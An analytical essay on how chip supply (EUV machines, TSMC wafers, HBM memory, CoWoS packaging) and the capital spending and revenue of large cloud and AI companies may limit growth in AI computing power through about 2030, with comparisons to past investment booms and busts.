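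ASML already planned to raise capacity by 30% for 2028, but now expects its planned supply to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. Some customers are asking about delivery in 2030, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). Upgrades to existing machines add some wafer capacity sooner. A shortage of new machines mostly affects fabs that haven't opened yet, so it will limit chip output in 2028 more than it does now.

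The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processor wafers. The industry calls its manufacturing processes 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm, with smaller numbers for newer processes. TSMC spent $40.9 billion on capital investment in 2025 (TSMC, 2026). *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports a budget of $60–64 billion for 2026, roughly 50% more.

Most of that money will produce no wafers for a year or more. TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona fab and is installing equipment, but it won't start production there until the third quarter of 2027, though that is earlier than first planned. An extra 3 nm fab in Taiwan should start production in the first half of 2028. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large. According to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because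 customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded.

The accelerator uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and SK hynix has almost half the market, according to a Nomura figure in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). Several memory makers plan to open new capacity in 2027, but DRAMeXchange, the memory research service of the Taiwanese firm TrendForce, expects it to add substantial output only in 2028.

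SK hynix says that customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. Customers' behaviour is better evidence of a shortage. Some of them, reportedly including Nvidia, are switching from 12-layer stacks to 8-layer ones, which lets them build more accelerators from the same supply of memory chips. A company would be unlikely to accept less memory in each accelerator unless memory limited how many it could build.

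The next stage is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the memory on a common base. Almost all high-end accelerators use a TSMC method called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks that year.

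Packaging capacity has since grown quickly. Epoch AI puts it at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025 and 90,000–110,000 at the end of 2026. The midpoints rise almost sevenfold in three years. In October TSMC still described demand for CoWoS as strong but promised customers enough capacity (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026), which it did not do for 3 nm wafers.

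Finally, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble the accelerators into servers and racks. They can usually expand in months because assembly needs neither EUV machines nor a fab. But a server also needs ordinary processors (CPUs) and memory. TrendForce (2026) reports that AI servers used to have one CPU for every eight GPUs and are moving to one for every four or fewer. As CPUs became easier to get in late 2026, server makers ordered more memory, and memory makers could not keep up, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* (2026).

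Memory was therefore probably the main bottleneck at the end of 2026, followed closely by 3 nm wafers. EUV machines may well become the main bottleneck once the new memory plants open.

### AI's growing share of the wafers

Until recently, AI chip output could grow much faster than the number of fabs because AI used so little of what fabs produced. If AI uses 12% of advanced wafers, AI chip makers can increase their wafer use about eightfold without new fabs if they outbid all other buyers, but any increase beyond that requires more fab capacity.

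If AI companies doubled their wafer use every year from 2025 while total wafer output grew by 30% a year, their share of output would rise from 12% in 2025 to 18% in 2026, 28% in 2027, 44% in 2028 and 67% in 2029. Doubling again in 2030 would require more wafers than all fabs produced. From then on, AI could use only as many additional wafers as new or improved fabs supplied.

That point may come sooner for the newest chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. These shares are much larger than Epoch AI's 12% because they cover all AI-related wafers at 3 nm alone. Epoch AI counts only four companies' accelerators across both 3 nm and 5 nm, and most of those accelerators still used 5 nm in 2025.

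The increase in AI's share of 3 nm wafers from 60% to 86% would by itself raise AI's use of them by 43% in one year. Taking every remaining wafer after that would add only another 16%. At the same pace, AI's share would reach 100% early in 2028.

Most of the displaced wafers would have gone into phones. SemiAnalysis calculates that moving a quarter of the 3 nm wafers used for smartphones to AI would yield about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin GPUs. The shift has been under way for years. SemiAnalysis reports that smartphones fell from 46% to 29% of TSMC's revenue while high-performance computing, which includes AI, rose from 36% to 58%. By the third quarter of 2026, smartphones were down to 21% and high-performance computing was up to 68%, according to 郑.

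The 2 nm process gives AI companies another supply of wafers to compete for, and TSMC expects to double 2 nm output in 2027. Apple took almost all of TSMC's 3 nm output when that process was new, but SemiAnalysis expects it to take less than half at 2 nm, which would leave AI companies less of Apple's production to displace.

### The memory shortage of 2026

HBM takes many more wafers than ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory, so when manufacturers switch wafers to HBM, they lose more ordinary DRAM than they gain in HBM. AI growth has also raised demand for ordinary DRAM and for NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off.

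Memory prices have risen sharply as a result. Large buyers usually negotiate contract prices for memory every quarter. TrendForce forecast that NAND contract prices would rise by 55–60% in the first quarter of 2026, according to I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*. It forecast a further rise of about 75% in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *DRAM and NAND contract prices to climb again in Q2*. Together, these increases would multiply prices by about 2.7 in six months. SK hynix's DRAM prices rose by almost 30% in the third quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026).

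In May, TrendForce forecast DRAM revenue of $618.7 billion for 2026, about four times the 2025 figure. According to MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* (2026), manufacturers took in $192.6 billion in the third quarter, more than the forecast implies for all of 2025. If DRAM output grew by 25% in 2026, a fourfold rise in revenue would mean the average price more than tripled. SK hynix reported an operating margin of 80%.

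HBM buyers were less affected by this at first because they negotiate prices once a year. TrendForce expects HBM contract prices to rise several-fold in 2027, according to DRAMeXchange's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026).

Higher prices also make spending a poor guide to how much computing power companies are adding. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that the large cloud companies' capital expenditure will rise by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, with memory accounting for 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. For every $100 these companies spent in 2025, they would spend $105 on things other than memory in 2026 and $95 in 2027. Their spending on processors, buildings and power equipment would therefore fall by 9% in 2027, even though their total spending would rise by half.

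That seems too extreme to take literally, since companies that plan to open many more data centres are unlikely to spend less on everything else. Even if TrendForce's estimate of the memory share is much too high, much of the extra money in 2027 will go to higher memory prices rather than more computing power.

Other industries are already using less memory. 聯合新聞網 reports that smartphone production keeps shrinking as memory costs rise, and that PC makers are putting less storage into mainstream models. Makers of televisions, set-top boxes and wearable devices earn too little profit per device to pay more for memory. PC makers may get less memory in 2027 than in 2026, as memory manufacturers move capacity to servers. The shortage also frees processor wafers for AI, because phone makers need fewer processors.

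Industry sources cited in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expect DRAM supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. This forecast is hard to reconcile with SK hynix's plan to ship about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter. The sources may be describing only the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts.

### When the shortage might end

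SK hynix (2026) expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030 because leading-edge processes are difficult and new plants take a long time to build. It also told investors that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). That includes orders still under negotiation. Signed long-term agreements cover a little over half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028.

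TrendForce expects relief sooner. In November it forecast that DRAM prices would rise by 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Prices at the end of 2027 would then be 8% to 31% higher than a year earlier. Another research firm, Counterpoint, expects them to stabilise around the middle of 2027.

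Later that month TrendForce set out two cases, reported in 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* (2026). In its base case, prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028. In its pessimistic case, meaning pessimistic for memory makers, prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027.

New factories explain part of the expected fall in memory prices, but TrendForce also expects weaker demand for servers. It mentions limits on electricity, stricter American policy on data centres after the midterm elections, new export controls on advanced chips, and the possibility that Nvidia will lend less to the smaller cloud companies that buy its hardware. Memory could therefore become cheaper partly because other limits on AI have tightened, leaving developers without the power or money for the data centres that would have used it.

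SK hynix assumes the market for AI data centre infrastructure will keep growing by 40% a year until 2030. TrendForce's forecast seems more useful for 2028, because it allows for other limits and TrendForce, unlike SK hynix, does not sell memory. The TrendForce forecast is much less informative about 2030.

### More chips and better chips

Total computing power equals the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each, so their growth rates multiply too. The growth rates that Pilz and colleagues found for leading supercomputers imply that performance per chip rose about 1.56-fold a year (2.5 divided by 1.6). If chips everywhere improved at that rate, Epoch AI's 2.3-fold yearly growth in installed capacity would mean that the number of chips in use grew about 1.5-fold a year:

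1.5 × 1.56 ≈ 2.3

Some of the improvement per chip comes from making chips bigger, which uses more of each wafer. TSMC makes packages with five times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, and is developing packages with nine and fourteen times that area, according to 张. Performance per wafer grows more slowly than performance per chip, and it matters more if fabs are the limit.

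The table separates growth in total wafer output from growth in AI's share of it. It assumes performance per wafer grows by 30% a year, and total wafer output grows by 30% in the first two rows and 50% in the third. The 43% growth in AI's share is SemiAnalysis's forecast for 3 nm wafers in 2027.

| Yearly growth factor | Wafers | AI's share | Performance per wafer | Computing power of new AI chips |
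|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share still rising | 1.3 | 1.43 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AI's share at its ceiling | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Ceiling, with faster fab construction | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.95 |

The third row is ambitious but has a recent precedent. Epoch AI's estimates imply that world output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers rose by about 53% in 2025, although TSMC was still increasing production on its fairly new 3 nm process.

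These rates describe new chips, and the compute stock reacts more slowly because it includes chips from earlier years. Suppose that yearly production has been growing 2.4-fold for a long time, then slows to 1.7-fold, and that no chips are retired. The stock would still double in the first year of the slowdown and grow about 1.8-fold in each of the next two. Data on installed computing power could therefore understate the slowdown for a year or two. The slower rate is still fast by the standards of most industries, but yearly production would take 4.4 years to grow tenfold instead of 2.6.

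### Can more spending shorten the wait?

Researchers disagree about whether chip factories would limit how fast a largely automated economy could grow. Those who doubt it point out that chips are a small part of the machinery and buildings such an economy would need, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, so it could put far more resources into making them. They add that growth need not slow if new factories always take two years to build, because companies that want output to double every year can start enough factories now to quadruple it in two years.

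Others reply that money may not be enough to expand such a complicated industry so quickly. Every leading-edge fab depends on ASML, which depends on specialist suppliers that would also have to expand. This might not limit growth during the economy's first doubling, but it could by the fourth. The optimistic view also relies on economic data that group chip-making into broader industries, which makes a slow stage of production easy to miss.

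There is more agreement about older processes, which do not need EUV machines and should be easier to expand. Accelerators made this way would do less computation per unit of electricity, so a developer using them would need an even larger grid connection.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether higher spending quickly increases supply. CoWoS packaging capacity grew almost sevenfold in three years once it became a bottleneck, and TSMC moved up the schedule for its Arizona fab. Memory revenue has risen fourfold, but so far this has mostly meant higher prices and profits rather than more output. Any fab that can deliver many chips before 2028 is already under construction, so for the next year or so extra spending will mainly decide who gets the chips.

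Spending can raise supply more in 2029 and 2030, but only if suppliers start building before the demand arrives. Memory makers are reluctant to take that risk alone because they have been through several gluts. SK hynix's agreements with 14 large customers usually run for five years, with deposits and agreed price ranges, so the buyers bear part of the cost if demand falls short. ASML's customers say that similar commitments are leading them to build sooner. ASML could also increase output faster if it received such commitments, and it is already looking for ways to exceed its planned 30% increase for 2028.

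## How long spending on computing can keep outgrowing the economy

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest operators of data centres, planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure (capex) for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Capex is spending on long-lived assets, which for these companies are mostly chips, servers and data-centre buildings. Three more years of 77% growth would take their annual capex to about $4 trillion in 2029.

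The plans have hardly changed since. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total of the companies' latest guidance, from late October, at $720–740 billion. Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave and Nebius plan to spend about another $243 billion combined, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*.

The table covers only the four largest companies. It assumes that output in 2026 is $32 trillion in the United States and $120 trillion worldwide, and that both grow 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

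| Year | Capex at 77% growth | Share of US output | Share of world output | Capex at 40% growth | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | 2.3% | 0.6% | $0.73 trillion | 2.3% |
| 2027 | $1.28 trillion | 3.8% | 1.0% | $1.02 trillion | 3.0% |
| 2028 | $2.27 trillion | 6.4% | 1.7% | $1.42 trillion | 4.0% |
| 2029 | $4.02 trillion | 10.9% | 2.9% | $1.99 trillion | 5.4% |

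All private investment in the United States, including housing, usually comes to 17% or 18% of output. Four companies would therefore be spending more than half that much in 2029, though some of it would be spent abroad. If their capital spending grew by 77% a year, it would exceed American output in 2034 and world output in 2036. Its growth has to slow before then and, judging by the companies' finances, will probably slow much sooner.

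### What the companies can pay for themselves

Until recently these companies could pay for their data centres with cash from their other businesses, but in the third quarter of 2026 their combined capex exceeded the cash their operations brought in. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex, was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta and $18.6 billion at Microsoft, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The four spent $207 billion on capex that quarter, so their operations must have brought in about $181 billion. Fitzgerald calculates that they had $62 billion of free cash flow over the previous twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

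They intend to spend more anyway. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely, which would be about 38% growth. Bank of America's estimate for the large cloud companies is as high as $1,163 billion, which would put their cash flow at about −$163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Even that estimate is only about 60% more than the four companies' plans for 2026. If TrendForce is right about memory prices, much of the extra money will not buy more computing power.

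The gap gets much larger by 2029 on the 77% path. If cash from operations grew by 20% a year, about as fast as big technology companies' profits have been growing, it would reach $1.25 trillion, less than a third of the $4 trillion of capex. Lenders and shareholders would have to supply almost $2.8 trillion that year. They are already uneasy about much smaller sums. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the four companies lost $900 billion of market value after their October results, and that Alphabet is planning to raise $85 billion from new shares and Meta is considering $95 billion.

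### The revenue needed to repay a year of capex

Investors will put up the money if they expect AI to earn enough. To see how much is enough, treat each year's capex as a loan that the assets have to pay off in equal yearly instalments while they last:

A = K · r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

R = A / m

K is the capex, r is the yearly cost of capital (the return that lenders and shareholders require), n is the life of the assets in years, and A is the yearly instalment. R is the customer revenue that would cover A, and m is the share of that revenue left for hardware and buildings after all other costs.

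Google says that about 65% of its recent technical investment went into servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and 35% into data centres, which last seven to 40. If the same split applies to all four companies, data centres last 20 years and capital costs 10% a year, the annual instalment on $725 billion is $138 billion.

The share m is harder to estimate. Anthropic spent about $10 billion, or 59% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. The cloud companies that received most of this money also had to pay for electricity and staff. If electricity and staff took 15% of the money, about half of what Anthropic's customers paid was left for hardware and buildings. If m is 50%, the capex of 2026 requires $276 billion of revenue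 a year.

| Assumptions | Yearly revenue to repay the $725 billion of 2026 | Yearly revenue to repay $4 trillion in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $276 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Servers last four years | $357 billion | $2.0 trillion |
| Capital costs 15% | $330 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| Only 30% of revenue is left for hardware | $460 billion | $2.6 trillion |

Each figure is the revenue needed to cover one year's capex, but companies that keep building have to earn enough to cover several years' capex at once. The calculation also treats all the spending as AI spending, which overstates the revenue needed from AI, because Amazon's capex includes warehouses and all four companies run plenty of ordinary software.

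### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI and Anthropic are the two largest companies whose main business is selling AI models. Anthropic's figures are better documented because it published a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI's figures mostly come from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

| Company and measure | Reported figure | Per year at that rate | Evidence |
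|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third-quarter revenue | $16.96 billion | $68 billion | Prospectus, unaudited |
| OpenAI, third-quarter revenue | $10 billion | $40 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue at the end of November | $50 billion | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |

Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic left the space for its October run rate blank, so the $68 billion figure is the quarter's revenue multiplied by four. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said on the record that its annualised revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September. The companies count revenue differently, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* points out, so their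 combined total of $118 billion is only approximate. That is about 43% of the $276 billion that one year's capex requires.

The comparison is unfair to the cloud companies because they have many other customers, so their own revenue is a useful second test. In the year to the third quarter, quarterly sales rose by about $16 billion at Google Cloud, $13 billion at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and $11 billion at Microsoft's Azure. Together, these increases add about $157 billion a year. The four companies' capex in 2025 was about $410 billion, and on the assumptions above, a cloud company needs about $92 billion a year from its customers to repay that amount. The new sales are therefore more than enough to repay the 2025 capex, and close to the $162 billion a year that the 2026 capex will need.

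This is better than one would expect from the warnings about AI spending. But some of those customers are paying with investors' money. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI had over $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough to cover losses of that size for about three years. The cloud companies get paid either way for now, but eventually the money has to come from people who use AI.

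### Epoch AI's argument that lead times will slow spending

Even a company with plenty of money may choose not to spend it all at once. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in computing hardware would soon slow because larger projects take longer to finish after the decision to build them.

A thousandfold increase in computing power would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers were incredulous. Epoch AI expects investors to proceed in steps of perhaps tenfold instead. At each step, a company would build computing capacity, release a product and find out what customers will pay before committing to the next step.

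Each step then takes longer than the one before, because a larger order uses up whatever capacity is already available and the company has to wait for someone to build more:

| Main constraint | Investment by one AI company | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
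| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in computing hardware adds about a year to the lead time for building it. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of hardware in 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that this was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

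Suppose a company multiplies its hardware by 2.2 in each round of investment, and a round lasts as long as the lead time. If the lead time is one year when spending is $15 billion, it is two years at $150 billion, where growth has fallen to about 1.5-fold a year, and almost three years at $1 trillion, where growth is 1.3-fold. The company reaches $1 trillion about five years later than it would if the lead time stayed at one year. The delay is this long, even over fewer than two tenfold steps, because growth keeps slowing as spending rises.

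The date this simple model gives depends heavily on the assumed lead times. Epoch AI's own table gives a lead time of two years or more at $15 billion. An extra year is then a smaller proportional increase, and the delay shrinks to about two and a half years. Epoch AI is also unsure how much time each tenfold increase adds. Late in the article it gives eight months instead of a year, and considers four months plausible. If each tenfold increase adds four months and the first lead time is one year, the delay would be about a year and a half. Epoch AI also acknowledges that companies can sometimes build much faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and that they can apply for permits before they have the money.

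### What companies have built and ordered since

OpenAI has grown faster since then. Its data centre capacity was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, capacity will have grown more than sixfold in two years, compared with less than fivefold at a rate of 2.2-fold a year.

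Companies have also been willing to order long before they know the returns. OpenAI has agreed to buy around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to $895.4 billion, and Google has $924 billion of purchase commitments of its own. (These should not be added up, since part of what Anthropic has promised to pay will go to Google.)

Anthropic's commitment is much more cautious than the total suggests, because the payments are spread over many years. About $69.8 billion is due within twelve months and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, and the rest is due by 2045. Anthropic is already spending about $40 billion a year on computing. Under the schedule, that rises to about $70 billion over the next year and then to an average of about $116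 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic will surely sign more contracts if sales keep growing. That would be the step-by-step investment that Epoch AI described, but with larger steps.

Companies' plans and results also show signs of long lead times. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Meta will start leasing large new data centres in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029. Anthropic needed more computing power in the third quarter than it had ordered, and bought $5.0 billion of it on short-term contracts at much higher prices. According to Rijo, Anthropic named this as a main cause of its $567 million operating loss that quarter.

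However, Anthropic did get the computing power. Earlier in the year it had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of a second site from xAI for up to $15 billion a year, which required no new construction. A company can rent at almost any scale if someone else has already built the data centre and will rent it out at an acceptable price, although Epoch AI's table lists renting as an option only below $30 million. The lead-time argument is therefore weak for a company that can outbid others for existing computing power, but much stronger for the world as a whole.

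### How long the leading laboratories can outgrow the rest

How much computing power a company can gain by outbidding others depends on how much the others have. Epoch AI compared the main AI developers' computing power with the world total at the end of 2025, using the Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, as the unit. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which 12 to 16 million were in operation if installation takes three to six months. OpenAI could use about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably a little over a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000.

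OpenAI and Anthropic together therefore had about 15–20% of the total. Even with xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the share was less than half. The rest ran social media recommendation systems, image generators, models from smaller developers and similar uses. Epoch AI describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual work, mainly because Google and Meta do not say how they divide their chips.

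OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. If the two leaders hold 20% and keep up those rates, their share rises by a third every year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

Their share of the world's AI chips would reach about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five, and they would need every chip before the end of the sixth year. If all five developers grew this fast from a combined share of 45%, they would need every chip in less than three years. In practice they would slow down earlier, because Meta will not give up the chips it uses to choose advertisements unless the price is very high.

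After that the leaders can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that for them to keep growing fourfold a year, world capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year, after allowing for better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $4 trillion in 2029. So the leading laboratories can keep up their pace for two or three years without an extraordinary increase in world spending, but they probably can't sustain it until 2030.

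Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop at that point, because even a company with flat spending would keep adding better chips to its stock for years.

### Can AI revenue grow fast enough?

People who expect the spending to continue can reasonably point out that AI revenue has grown faster than capex. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and it took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was nearly three times that of a year earlier. On this view, the companies are, if anything, building too slowly, because Anthropic had to pay a premium for computing power it had not ordered in time.

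Another part of the reply is that if AI becomes able to do much of the work people do, employers would pay far more for it than they now spend on software. Workers earn roughly half of world output, or about $60 trillion a year. In GATE, an economic model of AI automation, the optimal amount to invest in AI today is $25 trillion, a figure Epoch AI considers dubious. Still, on the assumptions used above, that investment would need $9.5 trillion of revenue a year, about 16% of what workers earn, so the figure is not absurd for someone who expects AI to do most jobs soon.

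The next table shows total capex from 2026 to 2029 and the revenue needed in 2030, again assuming half of that revenue is left for hardware. The third column gives the yearly growth required if OpenAI and Anthropic had to earn all of the revenue, starting from $118 billion at the end of 2026. The last column gives the growth required if other companies' AI products earn as much as those two companies do, both now and in 2030.

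| Yearly growth of capex to 2029 | AI revenue needed in 2030 | Growth if the two companies earn it all | Growth if others earn as much again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | $3.2 trillion | 2.3-fold a year | 1.9-fold a year |
| 40% | $2.0 trillion | 2.0-fold a year | 1.7-fold a year |
| None | $1.1 trillion | 1.7-fold a year | 1.5-fold a year |

These rates are lower than any full-year rate the two companies have reported, but they would have to last for four years, at a scale with few precedents. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX now have combined revenue of about $2.6 trillion a year, which is less than the revenue required from AI alone in the first row. Even if capex did not grow, AI revenue would still have to rise several-fold, because each year's new data centres need customers in addition to those using the existing ones.

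AI companies' revenue may not keep growing as fast as it has. Anthropic's rose by more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. Growth of 47% every quarter would still multiply revenue 4.6-fold a year, but it is a steep slowdown. OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter, and then its annualised rate stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Earlier in the autumn, OpenAI had reportedly told investors to expect $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Two months are too few to establish a trend, especially since customers were lukewarm about the model OpenAI released in that period.

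Anthropic can pay what its existing computing contracts require by the end of 2030 if its revenue grows about 1.5-fold a year and it keeps spending 59% of that revenue on computing. OpenAI would have to more than double its revenue every year to meet its own commitments while spending the same share. Both companies have large reserves, so neither has to cover each year's payments entirely from that year's revenue.

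Prices may be a bigger problem for the reply than demand, because competition keeps AI companies from charging as much as the workers they replace. OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively in 2026, and in October it introduced a model for routine tasks at half the price of two others. The $3.2 trillion in the table is only about 5% of what the world's workers earn. But if AI sells for a fifth of the wage for the same work, then to bring in $3.2 trillion it must do work worth about $16 trillion at today's wages, or about a quarter of all paid work. If it sells for half the wage, about a tenth would be enough.

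Amazon's own forecast is less ambitious. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars of annual revenue in five to ten years. To get there from its current $184 billion, AWS would have to grow by about 40% a year over five years or 18% a year over ten. Capex can't outgrow revenue for long if investors want their money back, so a company with Jassy's expectations has little reason to keep raising its capex by 77% a year.

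## Investment booms, busts and the risk of overbuilding

Growth in AI spending may slow abruptly. Industries that order expensive equipment years in advance have repeatedly built far more than their customers wanted and then almost stopped building. If the same happened with data centres and chip factories, computing power would grow more slowly for years, even if AI worked well.

### The capital cycle

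*Capital Returns* (Chancellor, 2016), a collection of reports by the investment firm Marathon, describes how overbuilding usually happens, in a pattern Marathon calls the capital cycle. An industry earns high profits, and its managers forecast that demand will keep growing. Banks earn fees by raising money for new factories, and a company's share price often rises when it announces one. Competitors expand too, partly for fear of losing customers. The new capacity opens a few years later, much of it at the same time, and prices fall. Companies then cancel projects, merge or close until supply has shrunk enough for profits to recover.

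Much of the trouble comes from the delay between ordering and opening. Economists have studied such delays since the 1930s with the cobweb model, whose usual example is pig farming. Farmers look at this year's price to decide how many pigs to raise, but sell them at next year's price:

Demand: Q(t) = a − b · P(t)

Supply: Q(t) = c + d · P(t−1)

Q is the number of pigs and P the price. The coefficients b and d measure how strongly buyers and farmers respond to price. If P* is the price at which the market would settle, setting demand equal to supply gives:

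P(t) − P* = −(d/b) · [P(t−1) − P*]

If d/b is 0.8, a price that starts $10 too high will be $8 too low the next year and $6.40 too high the year after, and the swings die out. If d/b is 1.25, each swing is larger than the last.

Economists have criticised the model for assuming that farmers don't learn from losing money this way every few years. But even a company that expects a glut doesn't know when it will come or whether its rivals will hold back. If a chip maker stops expanding and the boom lasts five more years, it may lose its best customers permanently.

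Data-centre builders can make the same mistake by misjudging demand. Suppose they have to order two years ahead and expect demand to grow by 50% a year, but it grows by 20%. Capacity reaches 2.25 times its starting level (1.5 × 1.5) and demand only 1.44 times (1.2 × 1.2), so customers use 64% of the capacity. If demand keeps growing by 20% a year, it takes almost two and a half more years to catch up. Builders added capacity equal to 75% of the starting level in the last year of the boom, but they need to add none until demand catches up. Orders for chips and transformers therefore collapse even though demand for computing is still growing.

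The same error does more harm when lead times are longer. Customers would use 80% of the capacity if it were delivered one year after being ordered, but only 41% if delivery took four years. If Epoch AI is right that larger projects take longer to complete, the risk of a serious glut grows with the size of the boom.

### Five earlier booms

| Boom | Investment | Fall | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
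| British railways, 1840s | Almost 7% of national income at the peak in 1847 | Railway shares lost about two-thirds from 1845 to 1850 | Next large wave of building in the 1860s |
| US telecoms, late 1990s | Over $100 billion a year at the peak | Investment roughly halved by 2003, and the Nasdaq share index lost 78% | Nasdaq regained its peak in 2015 |
| Dry-bulk shipping, 2000s | World fleet doubled from 2004 to 2009 | Daily rates for Panamax ships fell 90% | Rates still low in 2015 |
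| Mining, 2000s | Rose from about $30 billion to over $160 billion a year | Iron ore price fell about 70% by 2015 | New mines still opening in 2015 |
| Memory chips, early 2020s | Makers expanded to meet pandemic demand for PCs and phones | DRAM revenue fell by almost 40% in 2023 | SK hynix profitable again after a year of losses |

A new ship takes up to three years to deliver and a new iron ore mine up to nine years to open (Chancellor), so both industries kept adding capacity long after prices had collapsed. Memory makers, by contrast, could cut production within months, and AI soon gave them a new source of demand. They also cut investment, with SK hynix reducing its spending by about half in 2023. A new memory plant takes several years to build, so those cuts probably contributed to the memory shortage of 2026.

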